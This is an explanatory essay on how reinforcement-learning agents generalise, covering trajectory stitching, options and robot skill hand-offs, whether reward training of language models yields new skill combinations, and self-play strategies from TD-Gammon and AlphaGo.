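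A popular shortcut is to skip estimating values. Engineers label each recorded step with a goal that the run later reached, or with the run's return, and train a network to reproduce the step when given that label. This turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning, which is usually more stable. But suppose some recorded runs go from A through B to C, and others start elsewhere and go through B to E. The network then has no example of starting at A with E as the goal. If the only way out of A leads to B, it may still reach E. If another exit leads to F, its training doesn't determine which exit to take. A network that also takes its path so far as input has a further problem at B, because every recorded run that came from A continued from there to C.

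Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, found that networks trained on returns cannot stitch in general, even with infinite data. They can recover the best policy if the environment is deterministic and the recordings include runs that achieved the best return, but this can require a very large number of recordings. In their four-state example, a network needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ recordings to learn the better first move in a task of $H$ steps, which is ten billion for 20 steps. Value learning needs each useful step to appear somewhere in the data, but not all in the same run.

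Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, explained why more data does not solve the problem. If the people or programs being recorded never travel from A to E in one run, recording them for longer only yields more runs that stop at C. They also found that, in a standard set of mazes used to test stitching, most of the start and goal pairs in the test also appeared in the training data, so good scores had not required stitching. When they built mazes in which start and goal never appeared in the same run, two leading copying methods did badly. Ten times as much data barely helped one of them, and adding layers to its network made no difference.

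Their remedy changes the labels. The recorded step from A to B is labelled with the goal B. The remedy is to find another run that passes close to B and replace the label with a state that this run reached later, such as E. This gives the network an example of setting out from A for E. The change raised success rates on five of six maze tasks for one of the methods. It requires a measure of which states are close to each other, and a poor measure could join runs that do not meet. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) raises a similar objection, that such methods may pick goals the agent cannot reach.

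*QHyer* (2026) illustrates the difference between copying and value learning with a maze test. A network that copies runs according to their return went towards the wrong corner, while a value-learning method joined segments from several regions and reached the goal. This is one example, from a paper that proposes a rival to both methods.

### When runs never cross

In the example, both recordings pass through exactly the same state B. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, point out that this hardly ever happens outside small artificial problems. An ant walking on a sheet of paper will often cross its own path, but a fly in a room rarely will. A robot with a camera almost never makes two identical observations. Stitching then depends on whether the network gives similar values to similar states, so that what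 it learned near B in one recording carries over to the other.

In one study, agents moved boxes around a grid. For one test, an agent learned to move the boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter. It then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by combining two moves it had already learned. An agent trained by temporal-difference learning succeeded almost every time with one box, but it did steadily worse as boxes were added and never succeeded with four. A common mistake was to move one box on towards the final quarter before the others had reached the intermediate one. This left the boxes in an arrangement the agent had never seen in training, and it had not learned how to continue from there.

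In a second test, the agent could not encounter such an unfamiliar arrangement. It trained with three boxes, one of them already in place, and then had to move all three. Most of the methods did well, including Monte Carlo methods, which supposedly cannot stitch. Bortkiewicz and colleagues think the stitching came from the network's internal representation. Larger value networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance, and network size mattered more than the choice between temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning.

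The benefit of larger networks in the box-moving experiments seems to contradict Ghugare and colleagues, who found none. However, they enlarged a network that copied fixed recordings, while the box-moving agents estimated values and collected 500 million steps of their own experience. Scale may help value estimates generalise without helping a network that copies recordings, but nobody has shown this by changing one factor at a time. The box-moving experiments also used small grids with six possible actions, so it is uncertain whether larger networks would help a real robot as much.

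Another approach is to join segments of runs, or "stitch" them, explicitly. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a graph, using a learned measure of how far apart states are in time. According to the paper, most earlier attempts to improve stitching suited only a single task or simple descriptions of the goal.

### Skills with a start and a stop

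So far the agent has chosen one small action at a time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave a definition of a skill that an agent can choose as a unit. They called it an *option*, and it has three parts:

- a set of states in which the agent can start it;
- a policy that chooses actions while it runs;
- a condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state.

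Opening a door is an example of an option, a skill that can take several steps. The robot can start this option wherever there is a door. The option's policy guides the robot as it reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops when the door is open. A higher-level policy then chooses the next option, just as an ordinary policy chooses the next action. An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the higher-level policy can mix the two. Agents that save skills as text or code separate the skills from the policy that chooses among them in much the same way.

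Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of four rooms connected by short hallways. They built eight options, each taking the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two exits. The agent had a model of the grid and calculated values in repeated rounds. When the goal was in a hallway and the agent planned with single steps, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round. When it planned with the options instead, it had an optimal policy for the whole grid after two rounds.

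When the goal was in the middle of a room, the options, or skills, could never fully solve the task alone because they all ended in hallways. An agent that learned by trial and error with only these options sometimes reached the goal by chance while moving from one hallway to another. When the agent could also take single steps, planning gave nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth round. Skills speed up the search for a solution, but they can also put it out of reach if the agent can't take other actions.

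Options can be combined simultaneously as well as in sequence. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) compares basic skills to piano keys, which the agent can also play as chords, such as walking while grasping an object. Each skill has its own *pseudo-reward*, a signal that defines what the skill is for, and a chord is a weighted sum of these signals. The agent uses successor features and generalised policy improvement to choose actions for the sum. This is more reliable than averaging the skills' movements, because if one skill steers left around a pillar and another steers right, the average hits the pillar. As with the red and blue items, the result can be an action that none of the basic skills would have chosen. Weights can also be negative, so the agent can walk while avoiding objects it would otherwise grasp.

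In one test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart, and then had to chase a target that moved each time the robot reached it. Robots that could blend the three skills did considerably better than one that could only switch between them, and they used blends mostly for directions between the three. In another test, an agent had to keep its levels of two nutrients within limits by choosing among three foods. If an agent may want, avoid or ignore each nutrient, covering every combination of $m$ nutrients takes $3^m$ separate skills. For ten nutrients that is 59,049 skills, whereas blending needs only ten basic skills, one per nutrient.

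The keyboard also works with more kinds of reward than the earlier method. An agent that keeps one set of weights for a whole task needs a reward that is a weighted sum of its features. With the keyboard, the agent can play different chords one after another, and the higher-level policy that chooses them can learn from any reward. However, this policy has to learn which chord to play when, so the new task requires some training. The keyboard also needs a set of skills to combine. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) notes that earlier results with the keyboard depended on handcrafted skills, and it replaces them with ones that the agent derives from its own predictions of which states it will visit.

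### Failures at the hand-off

In the theory, an agent knows which states each option can start from. When a robot learns a skill from demonstrations, nobody knows exactly which states the skill will work from, only that they are like those in its training. If the previous skill leaves the robot or the objects in positions slightly different from those in training, the next skill may fail. *LodeStar* (2025) describes such "hand-off" failures as a common result of simply running skills one after another.

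Skills used in sequence can fail far more often than their individual success rates would suggest. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) reports results for chains of three robot skills. When tested separately, from their normal starting positions, the skills succeeded 79.0 per cent of the time on average. If failures were independent, about 49 per cent of the chains should have succeeded, but only 7.6 per cent did. Of all attempts, 88.5 per cent got through the first skill and 34.3 per cent got through the second. The paper proposes a monitor that detects when a skill has stalled and an extra learned skill that returns the scene to a familiar arrangement before the robot resumes.

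*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) found the same pattern in household tasks. From carefully chosen starting states, a robot policy opened doors in 7 of 7 attempts and picked up objects in 28 of 29. The same networks became unreliable when they started from wherever the previous skill had ended. The two tests judged success by different criteria, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but skills that scored highly on their own did stall within a longer task.

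Besides the problem of starting positions, something has to choose the sequence of skills. In *RoboHiMan* (2025), robot policies without a separate planner had almost no success on longer tasks, although combining skills they had already learned could in principle solve all of these tasks. More varied training data made little difference to these policies. Practice on combined tasks improved performance, but overall success remained low.

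Some recent systems do better. The robot in *Decompose and Reorganize* (2026) had learned to pass an object from one hand to the other. Its planner was given the goal of having every roll of tape in a basket, but was not told which skill to use. For three rolls, it produced a 21-step plan that used the hand-over repeatedly. In *BrickCraft-Duo* (2026), a two-armed robot combined its assembly skills to build two of the shorter brick models in 5 of 5 and 4 of 5 attempts. On three harder models, it succeeded in 4, 4 and 3 of 5 attempts after people corrected the skills that were failing. Five attempts per model is a small sample, and for the harder models, people had taught the robot how to get past difficulties they had seen in the combined task.

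### What designers have to supply

The less a method asks designers to describe in advance, the less specified a task it can handle. The methods differ in what they ask for:

| Method | What designers supply | New tasks it can handle | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features | Features, or a set of tasks from which to learn them, and practice on several rewards | Any new weighting of those features in the same environment | A reward for something the features do not measure |
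| Stitching | Experience that covers the necessary steps, and a goal or reward | Starts and goals that never appeared in the same run | A step, or a combination of objects, unlike anything in the data |
| Options | Skills, or a way to discover them, and a goal or reward for the higher-level policy | Tasks that some sequence or blend of the skills solves | Hand-off failures, and movements that no skill includes |

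With all of these methods, someone other than the agent still has to provide a goal, a reward or a set of weights when the new task arrives, though the task can be one that the designers never considered.

The delivery robot that uses a tray as a doorstop shows the limits of these methods. Suppose a removal firm rewards it for every minute that the door stays open. A feature for open doors would let the robot represent this task, but its successor features would not lead it to choose the tray, because it never practised with trays near a door. Stitching would not help either, since no recorded run contains a tray under a door. With options, the robot could open the door and then put the tray down in the doorway, if its tray skill works there. It would still have to try this at least once to learn that the door stays open, unless it knew about doorstops from another source, such as a language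 model.

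## Whether language models trained by reward form new combinations of skills

A language model is trained on text that mentions doorstops, so it could supply the idea that the delivery robot lacked. Developers build such a model in stages. In *pretraining*, an algorithm adjusts a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text, which produces a *base model*. Developers may then train it on worked examples, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*, and many now add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this last stage can give a model new abilities or only makes it use more reliably what it picked up in pretraining.

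### Self-checking and repeated attempts

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it had trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers in a fixed format. As training went on, the model began to go back over its steps and try other approaches. DeepSeek reported that nobody had programmed the self-checking.

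The algorithm was *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which most of the experiments below also use. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then calculates

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If one answer out of 16 is correct and earns 1, its $A_i$ is about 3.9, and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

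Critics soon questioned whether the self-checking was new. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that base models, including the one DeepSeek had started from, already wrote self-checking passages. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models trained by reward with their base models using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models matched or outperformed them with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do.

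An invented example shows how a base model can overtake a trained one when both are allowed more attempts. Suppose the base model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt. It will solve about 1 per cent of the problems in one attempt and about 72 per cent within 128. Suppose the trained model always solves 70 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 70 per cent however often it tries, so it is far ahead after one attempt and slightly behind after 128. Training has made the model much more reliable on most of the problems, but it can no longer solve the others.

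An average of this kind can also hide gains. If the base model never solves a few of the problems, a trained model could solve all of those and still score lower than the base model overall.

### Solutions the base model almost never finds

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, gave the sceptical view a mathematical form. Let $Q$ be the probability that the base model answers a certain prompt correctly. Training rewards correct answers but also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, and a number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under these rules answers correctly with probability

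$$f(Q) = \frac{aQ}{(1-Q) + aQ}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $a$. If $a$ is 100, a model that was right 1 per cent of the time will be right about half the time, while a model that was right once in 10,000 attempts will be right only about 1 per cent of the time. If $Q$ is zero, it stays at zero.

For a real model, $Q$ is hardly ever exactly zero, as Ni and colleagues note, because the network gives almost every sequence of words some tiny probability. If any probability above zero counts as an existing ability, reinforcement learning never creates a new one. This standard is as unhelpful as Samuel's claim that a machine puts out only what has been put in. A more useful question is whether training can reach solutions that the base model would practically never produce.

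Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

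Rewarding only complete solutions did not improve the model, because it never produced any. The researchers therefore started by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. The rate of complete solutions remained below 1 per cent, but the model now found one occasionally. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more training steps, then rose sharply. By the end, the model solved all the test puzzles.

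This result is hard to describe as making an existing ability more reliable. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that an answer earns either full reward or none. It also doesn't prove that the base model had no chance of success. If the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and failed every time, its success rate could still have been about 1 in 4,000.

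On another family of Manufactoria puzzles, the same model earned some partial credit but never produced a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only some kinds worked. Practice with other tape patterns led to near-complete mastery of the colour sequences, while practice on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers did not.

### Practising skills separately or together

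In the Manufactoria puzzles, a model learned a new skill rather than combining old ones. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied combination directly, using functions that each transform a string of characters in a fixed way. Once a model had learned functions $f$ and $g$ separately, reinforcement learning on nested functions taught it to work out nestings it had not practised, including ones with more than two functions. The ability also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next word on the same data had none of these effects.

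Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, extended this test. They used 24 functions and 10 ways of passing results between steps, so that a problem might ask for $f_7(f_{11}(x), f_3(x))$. A model first learned from worked solutions to three-step problems. The researchers then gave it 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or three-step problems, and tested it on four-step combinations it had never seen:

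| Reinforcement learning on | Accuracy on unseen four-step problems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% |
| Single functions | 14.8% |
| Three-step problems | 42.6% |

Practice on single functions tripled the score, but practice on combinations raised it almost ninefold. In another experiment, Kong and colleagues left 8 of the 24 functions out of reinforcement learning, then added them back in different ways. Practising the missing functions one at a time did little to improve performance on longer problems that used them, but practising them in combinations restored much of the lost performance.

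The researchers also found that the model combined functions best when the combinations in its worked examples did not overlap with those it practised for reward. The worked examples still needed to include every function. When they left four functions out of the examples, accuracy on unseen three-step problems after reinforcement learning was 36 instead of 55 per cent.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same imbalance in list-editing tasks. For example, given the list [1, 2, 3], a model might have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from 0, the correct results are [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. One copy of the model practised single operations and another practised whole sequences, for the same number of training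 steps. Practising single operations helped little or not at all with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. The copy that practised sequences improved at them and was about as good at single operations as the copy that practised only those.

Part of the explanation is that errors build up. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, independently, will get all 30 steps of a task right only 55 per cent of the time. He and colleagues proved a more general bound on the probability of failure:

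$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \leq C_T\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single-step tasks, and $C_T$ measures how poorly those tasks cover the situations that arise in a task of $T$ steps. With the best possible coverage, $C_T$ equals $T$, so 30 steps and a 2 per cent error rate give a bound of 60 per cent. The bound is higher if situations in the middle of a task are rare in single-step practice. Robots have a similar problem when one skill leaves objects in positions from which the next skill has never started.

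The largest gap appeared in a task that required solving several branches and then merging the results. All the models could do the individual steps almost perfectly, but as the problems got longer, the score of the model trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero on the whole task. In a small trial with software tools, training on requests that needed one function call also carried over poorly to requests that needed several.

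### When practice on combinations still fails

These experiments all started from models whose pretraining data the researchers had not chosen, so the data could have included similar combinations. Ni and colleagues ruled this out by training a small network of 45 million parameters from scratch. It learned two operations on five-character strings. One replaced each character with another according to a fixed table, and the other moved the first character to the end. The pretraining data included each operation applied twice in a row but never one followed by the other.

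The network scored 0 per cent on the mixed sequence. Reinforcement learning didn't help, even when the researchers rewarded the network for the mixed sequence itself, presumably because it never produced a correct answer to reward. When 2.5 per cent of the pretraining examples were mixed sequences, the network scored 75 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised this by up to 10 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of the 67 million pretraining examples is about 1.7 million.

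Larger models have had similar trouble in mathematics. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on pairs of skills and tested it on problems that required both. After reinforcement learning, the model often scored above 69 per cent on the separate skills, although its score on one of them, matching patterns of letters, rose only from 6 to 22 per cent. Its scores on the combined problems improved little or not at all. The two largest gains were 7.5 and 15 percentage points, and they shrank when the researchers replaced one skill in each pair with a related one.

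One pair shows how hard it is to say what counts as a combination. The model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial. The test then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

$$x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1 \quad \text{and} \quad x^4 - 3x^2 - 4$$

The two polynomials factor into $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$. This factor has no real roots, so a model that looked for shared real roots would find none and answer that the polynomials have no common factor. To succeed, it would have to factor the polynomials further or apply the division procedure for whole numbers, which also works for polynomials. The researchers count this as combining two skills, but it also requires a step that neither skill includes.

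Problems that called for a completely different strategy were harder still, and accuracy on most of them stayed near zero. In one case, using reinforcement learning to practise the standard method lowered the model's accuracy on a set of unusual problems about the rank of a matrix from 70 per cent to about 40 per cent.

### Letting a program do the combining

A second experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe* had a very different outcome. The model had to write programs that simulated balls bouncing inside polygons. It practised on 1,000 examples of each of six kinds of problem: rotating objects, rotating containers, moving containers, gravity, several containers, and several objects. The training problems did not combine these features. On unseen combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, the model's programs were fully correct 60 to 70 per cent of the time, up from almost never before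 training. The model still could not solve problems in which special starting conditions made a ball repeat the same path forever.

Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because the model can merge one piece of a simulation with another without inventing a new line of reasoning. Two other differences may matter. First, every practice program was already a complete simulation that had to handle movement and collisions together, so the model had practised making parts of a program work together. Second, a computer ran the finished program, whereas in the list tasks the model had to keep track of every intermediate result itself, and one mistake could make the later results wrong.

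Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, took this division of labour further by using a *harness*, the software around a language model that controls what text the model sees and carries out its commands. In their preferred design, a long document stays outside the model's context. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, passes the pieces to new calls of a language model, and combines the answers. After reinforcement learning on short tasks, this system also did well on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The same model without a harness improved less on the long versions, though it often scored higher on the short ones.

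Some of what the system learned carried over to other subjects. Practice at finding texts with a similar writing style improved its searches for similar mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues argue that this works because the system breaks an unfamiliar task into calls that each look familiar. If the model can't do those smaller jobs, the harness will not help. A sceptic might object that the program, not the neural network, combines the skills, but the model wrote that program, and someone who needs the answer can judge the system as a whole.

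### Longer chains and new structures

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) criticised earlier experiments, including those of Yuan and colleagues, for confusing the ability to handle longer problems with the ability to handle new structures. A model that learns to nest two functions and then nests four may only be repeating a familiar procedure more often. To separate the two abilities, Park and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, for example, one answer is $2 \times 2 \times 3 + 4$.

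Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on puzzles with three or four numbers. Within 32 attempts, the models solved 68 to 75 per cent of five-number puzzles and 41 to 45 per cent of six-number puzzles, depending on model size. To test whether the models could handle new structures as well as longer puzzles, the researchers removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form $A/B + C$, along with its four-number extensions, such as $A/(B+C) + D$. The smallest model still learned to use these patterns, starting with the three-number form.

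The base models could already write expressions of this shape, but they hardly ever did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. This fits both the sceptical view that the patterns were there from the start and the optimistic view that the model learned when to use them, and Park and colleagues deliberately did not choose between the two.

Their more original result is that some structures are much harder than others of the same length. When the last operation was division, the smallest model was correct 88 per cent of the time if the expression split evenly, as in $(A+B)/(C+D)$, but 61 per cent of the time if all the complexity was on the right, as in $A/(B - C/D)$. The gap was smaller for the largest model, which scored 91 and 80 per cent. To make 24 from 8, 3, 8 and 3, a model can write $8/(3 - 8/3)$, but it has to begin with "8 divided by" before it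 has written the bracket that makes this first step useful. Park and colleagues think that this need to plan ahead is the main obstacle.

### How well three conditions explain the results

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if training by reward produces working combinations when three conditions hold:

- The model can already do the parts.
- Its training includes some combinations, though not necessarily the ones in the test.
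- The test requires no operation beyond the parts.

| Experiment | Parts known? | Combinations in training? | New operation needed? | Result on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, nested functions | Yes | Yes | No | Success, including longer nestings |
| Kong and colleagues, three-step practice | Yes | Yes | No | 4.8% to 42.6% |
| Kong and colleagues, single-function practice | Yes | Only in worked examples | No | 4.8% to 14.8% |
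| He and colleagues, single-operation practice | Yes | No | No | Little or no gain on mixed sequences |
| He and colleagues, tasks with unfamiliar skills | Partly | Yes | Yes | Modest gains |
| Park and colleagues, missing pattern | Yes | Yes | No | Success |
| Sun and colleagues, mathematics | Mostly | No | Arguably | Little or no gain in most cases |
| Sun and colleagues, bouncing balls | Yes, after training | No | No | Near zero to 60–70% |
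| Sun and colleagues, colour sequences | Not shown | No | Yes | 0% to 100% |
| Ni and colleagues, reward for the mixed sequence | Yes | Yes, but only for reward | No | 0% |

Several rows do not fit the second condition. The bouncing-ball programs worked even though reinforcement learning included none of the tested combinations. Counting combinations from pretraining could explain this result, since the base model must have read many programs with several interacting parts, but it would make the condition nearly useless for predicting which models will succeed. The models in the mathematics and list experiments had probably read plenty of worked mathematics and code too, and practice on separate skills helped them far less.

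The conditions would also have predicted success for the small network trained from scratch, which failed. It knew both operations, practised the combination for reward, and needed nothing new, but its score stayed at zero. The model in Kong and colleagues' experiments got 4.8 per cent of the four-step problems right even before reinforcement learning. The outcome may depend on whether the model succeeds often enough for the reward to have something to strengthen. That would also explain why partial credit made training work on the colour-sequence puzzles, where the conditions would have predicted failure.

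The conditions also do not explain why two Countdown patterns with the same number of operations differ so much in difficulty. The polynomial problem shows that researchers can disagree about whether a test needs a new operation, so the third condition is easy to adjust after the result is known.

The conditions are therefore a rough guide, and nobody has tested them by varying all three in the same model. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer on artificial tasks, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that companies now sell. The researchers also chose the combinations in advance, so a model that succeeded did something its training had not specified but its designers were looking for.

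The results on unseen combinations nevertheless weaken the claim that reward only makes existing answers more likely. The theorem by Ni and colleagues treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all prompts. In the string experiment, reinforcement learning strengthened answers to three-step problems, and the model then got better at four-step problems it had never practised, so it must have learned something more general than the three-step answers. The model had already learned the functions and some ways of combining them from pretraining and worked examples, but reward made it much better at applying them to new cases.

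## Strategies that came out of self-play and competition

If a model never solves any of its practice problems, the reward has no successful behaviour to strengthen, so its trainers have to find easier problems or give partial credit. In a competitive game, they can instead use *self-play*, in which a program learns by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself, so that its opponent is always about as good as it is.

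A beginner with a 1 per cent chance of beating an expert will lose all 16 games in a batch about 85 per cent of the time. When that happens, an algorithm such as GRPO, which compares results within a batch, would learn nothing. If the beginner plays an equally good copy of itself instead, the chance that all 16 games have the same result is about 1 in 33,000.

Self-play also keeps changing what the agent has to learn. Let $J(\pi,\mu)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ against an opponent with policy $\mu$. An ordinary task has no opponent, so an agent that has solved it has nothing more to learn. In self-play, every improvement in $\mu$ changes $J(\pi,\mu)$, even if $\pi$ stays the same. A strategy that used to win may start to lose, and a move that was pointless may become the best one available. Researchers call the resulting series of increasingly hard problems an *autocurriculum*.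 The designers write the rules and reward winning, but they do not choose the problems or their order.

Self-play doesn't always lead to better play. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that keeps adapting to its opponent's latest habit will switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each choice beats the one before, but the agent never improves. Whether self-play produces anything useful therefore depends on the game. The earliest lasting evidence that it can produce something useful comes from backgammon.

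### An opening that experts adopted

In backgammon, two players race their pieces in opposite directions along a track, moving by the roll of dice. A piece standing alone can be hit and sent back to the start. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a neural network that learned to estimate the likely outcome of any position. During training the network chose the moves for both sides, always picking the one that led to the position it rated highest for the player whose turn it was. After each move, the algorithm changed the weights $w$ by

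$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

where $Y_t$ is the network's estimate at move $t$, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ measures how much each weight affects the estimate at move $k$. If the estimate rises from one move to the next, the algorithm also raises the estimates for earlier positions. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 makes this correction smaller for positions further back. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of $Y_{t+1}$.

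TD-Gammon's weights started at random, so its first games were aimless and could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit lone pieces and to avoid leaving its own exposed. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the raw position played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program Tesauro had trained on expert games. He then added features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon, so the much stronger TD-Gammon that impressed experts was not entirely self-taught. One later version lost a 40-game series against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

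TD-Gammon changed how backgammon experts played some opening rolls. For about 30 years, nearly all experts who opened with a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to "slot", moving a piece from their 6 point to their 5 point. This exposed the piece, but could quickly lead to a strong position if the opponent failed to hit it. TD-Gammon rated "splitting" higher, which meant separating the two pieces furthest from home by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, and a few top players tried the new move, some of whom did well in tournaments. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

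The analysis was a *rollout*, in which a program plays out each option thousands of times with different dice and compares the results. TD-Gammon was therefore used to test its own choice of move, and a flaw in its play could have affected both the choice and the test. The tournament results are more independent evidence, although strong players may win with a new move because of their skill. For another of the program's suggestions, the only evidence is from rollouts. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester made a play that looked obvious and that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon later found an alternative worth nearly a tenth of a point more, and Tesauro reports that most experts accepted it.

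Tesauro thought the dice were one reason for the program's success, because they kept leading it into new positions. In a game without chance, a program that plays itself may see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work there. Researchers had already found such problems in checkers and Go. Tesauro suggested varying the starting positions or adding some randomness to the choice of moves.

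### A move that people would almost never play

The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had learned from human games as well as from self-play, so it could estimate how likely a person was to make a given move. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) reports that it put the chance of a person playing move 37 of the second game at 1 in 10,000. A Go board has 361 points, and at most 36 were occupied at the time, so AlphaGo's estimate was about 30 times lower than the chance of picking that move at random.

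This estimate is better evidence of novelty than the spectators' astonishment, because it came from a model of human play and hindsight could not have inflated it. However, it measures only how unusual the move was, and bad moves are unusual too.

AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, started with only the rules and learned by playing itself, without human games. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (2019), it won 89 games to 11 against a version of AlphaGo that had beaten all the leading professionals it faced. One of them was Ke Jie, then the world's top player. After losing, he concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

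*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis of human Go games from the last 300 years. Over that period, players' moves increasingly matched those chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, so people had apparently been moving towards the same style of play for centuries. The proportion of matching moves then rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became available to the public.

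### What professional Go players learned

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured the change in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, the Go program KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the one the person had played. The quality of the human move was

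$$\text{quality} = 100 - (W_{\text{KataGo}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

where each $W$ is a percentage chance of winning. If KataGo's move would win 52 per cent of the time and the human move 49 per cent, the human move scores 97.

Quality changed little for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also left known paths sooner. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in their records. Their regression, which allows for differences between players and between stages of the game, gives the following average quality, in percentage points relative to the top left cell:

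| | Before superhuman programs | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

After AlphaGo, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. New moves had typically been worse than other moves before AlphaGo. Afterwards the gap had almost closed, but new moves were still no better on average. The study's title suggests that novelty improves decisions. The figures are also consistent with players having learned which new moves were safe to try.

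Players might simply have memorised what the programs did. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and the quality of the rest still rose.
- Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, which makes memorising the right reply practically impossible.
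- Players replied better even when their opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommended move.
- Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier records, so that borrowed ideas would no longer count as new, hardly changed the trend in novelty.

A remaining weakness is that KataGo belongs to the same family of programs that the professionals were studying, so a rising score could partly reflect closer agreement with its evaluations. These programs beat every human player, so closer agreement with them is probably an improvement, but the study has no separate measure of quality to confirm it.

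Shin and colleagues do not claim to prove that the programs caused the improvement. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes two further findings that make this explanation more likely. In one study, the quality of play stayed level until early 2017, when a free program of this kind came out, and then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. This suggests that players gained more from working with a program than from watching the match in 2016. In the other study, Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did.

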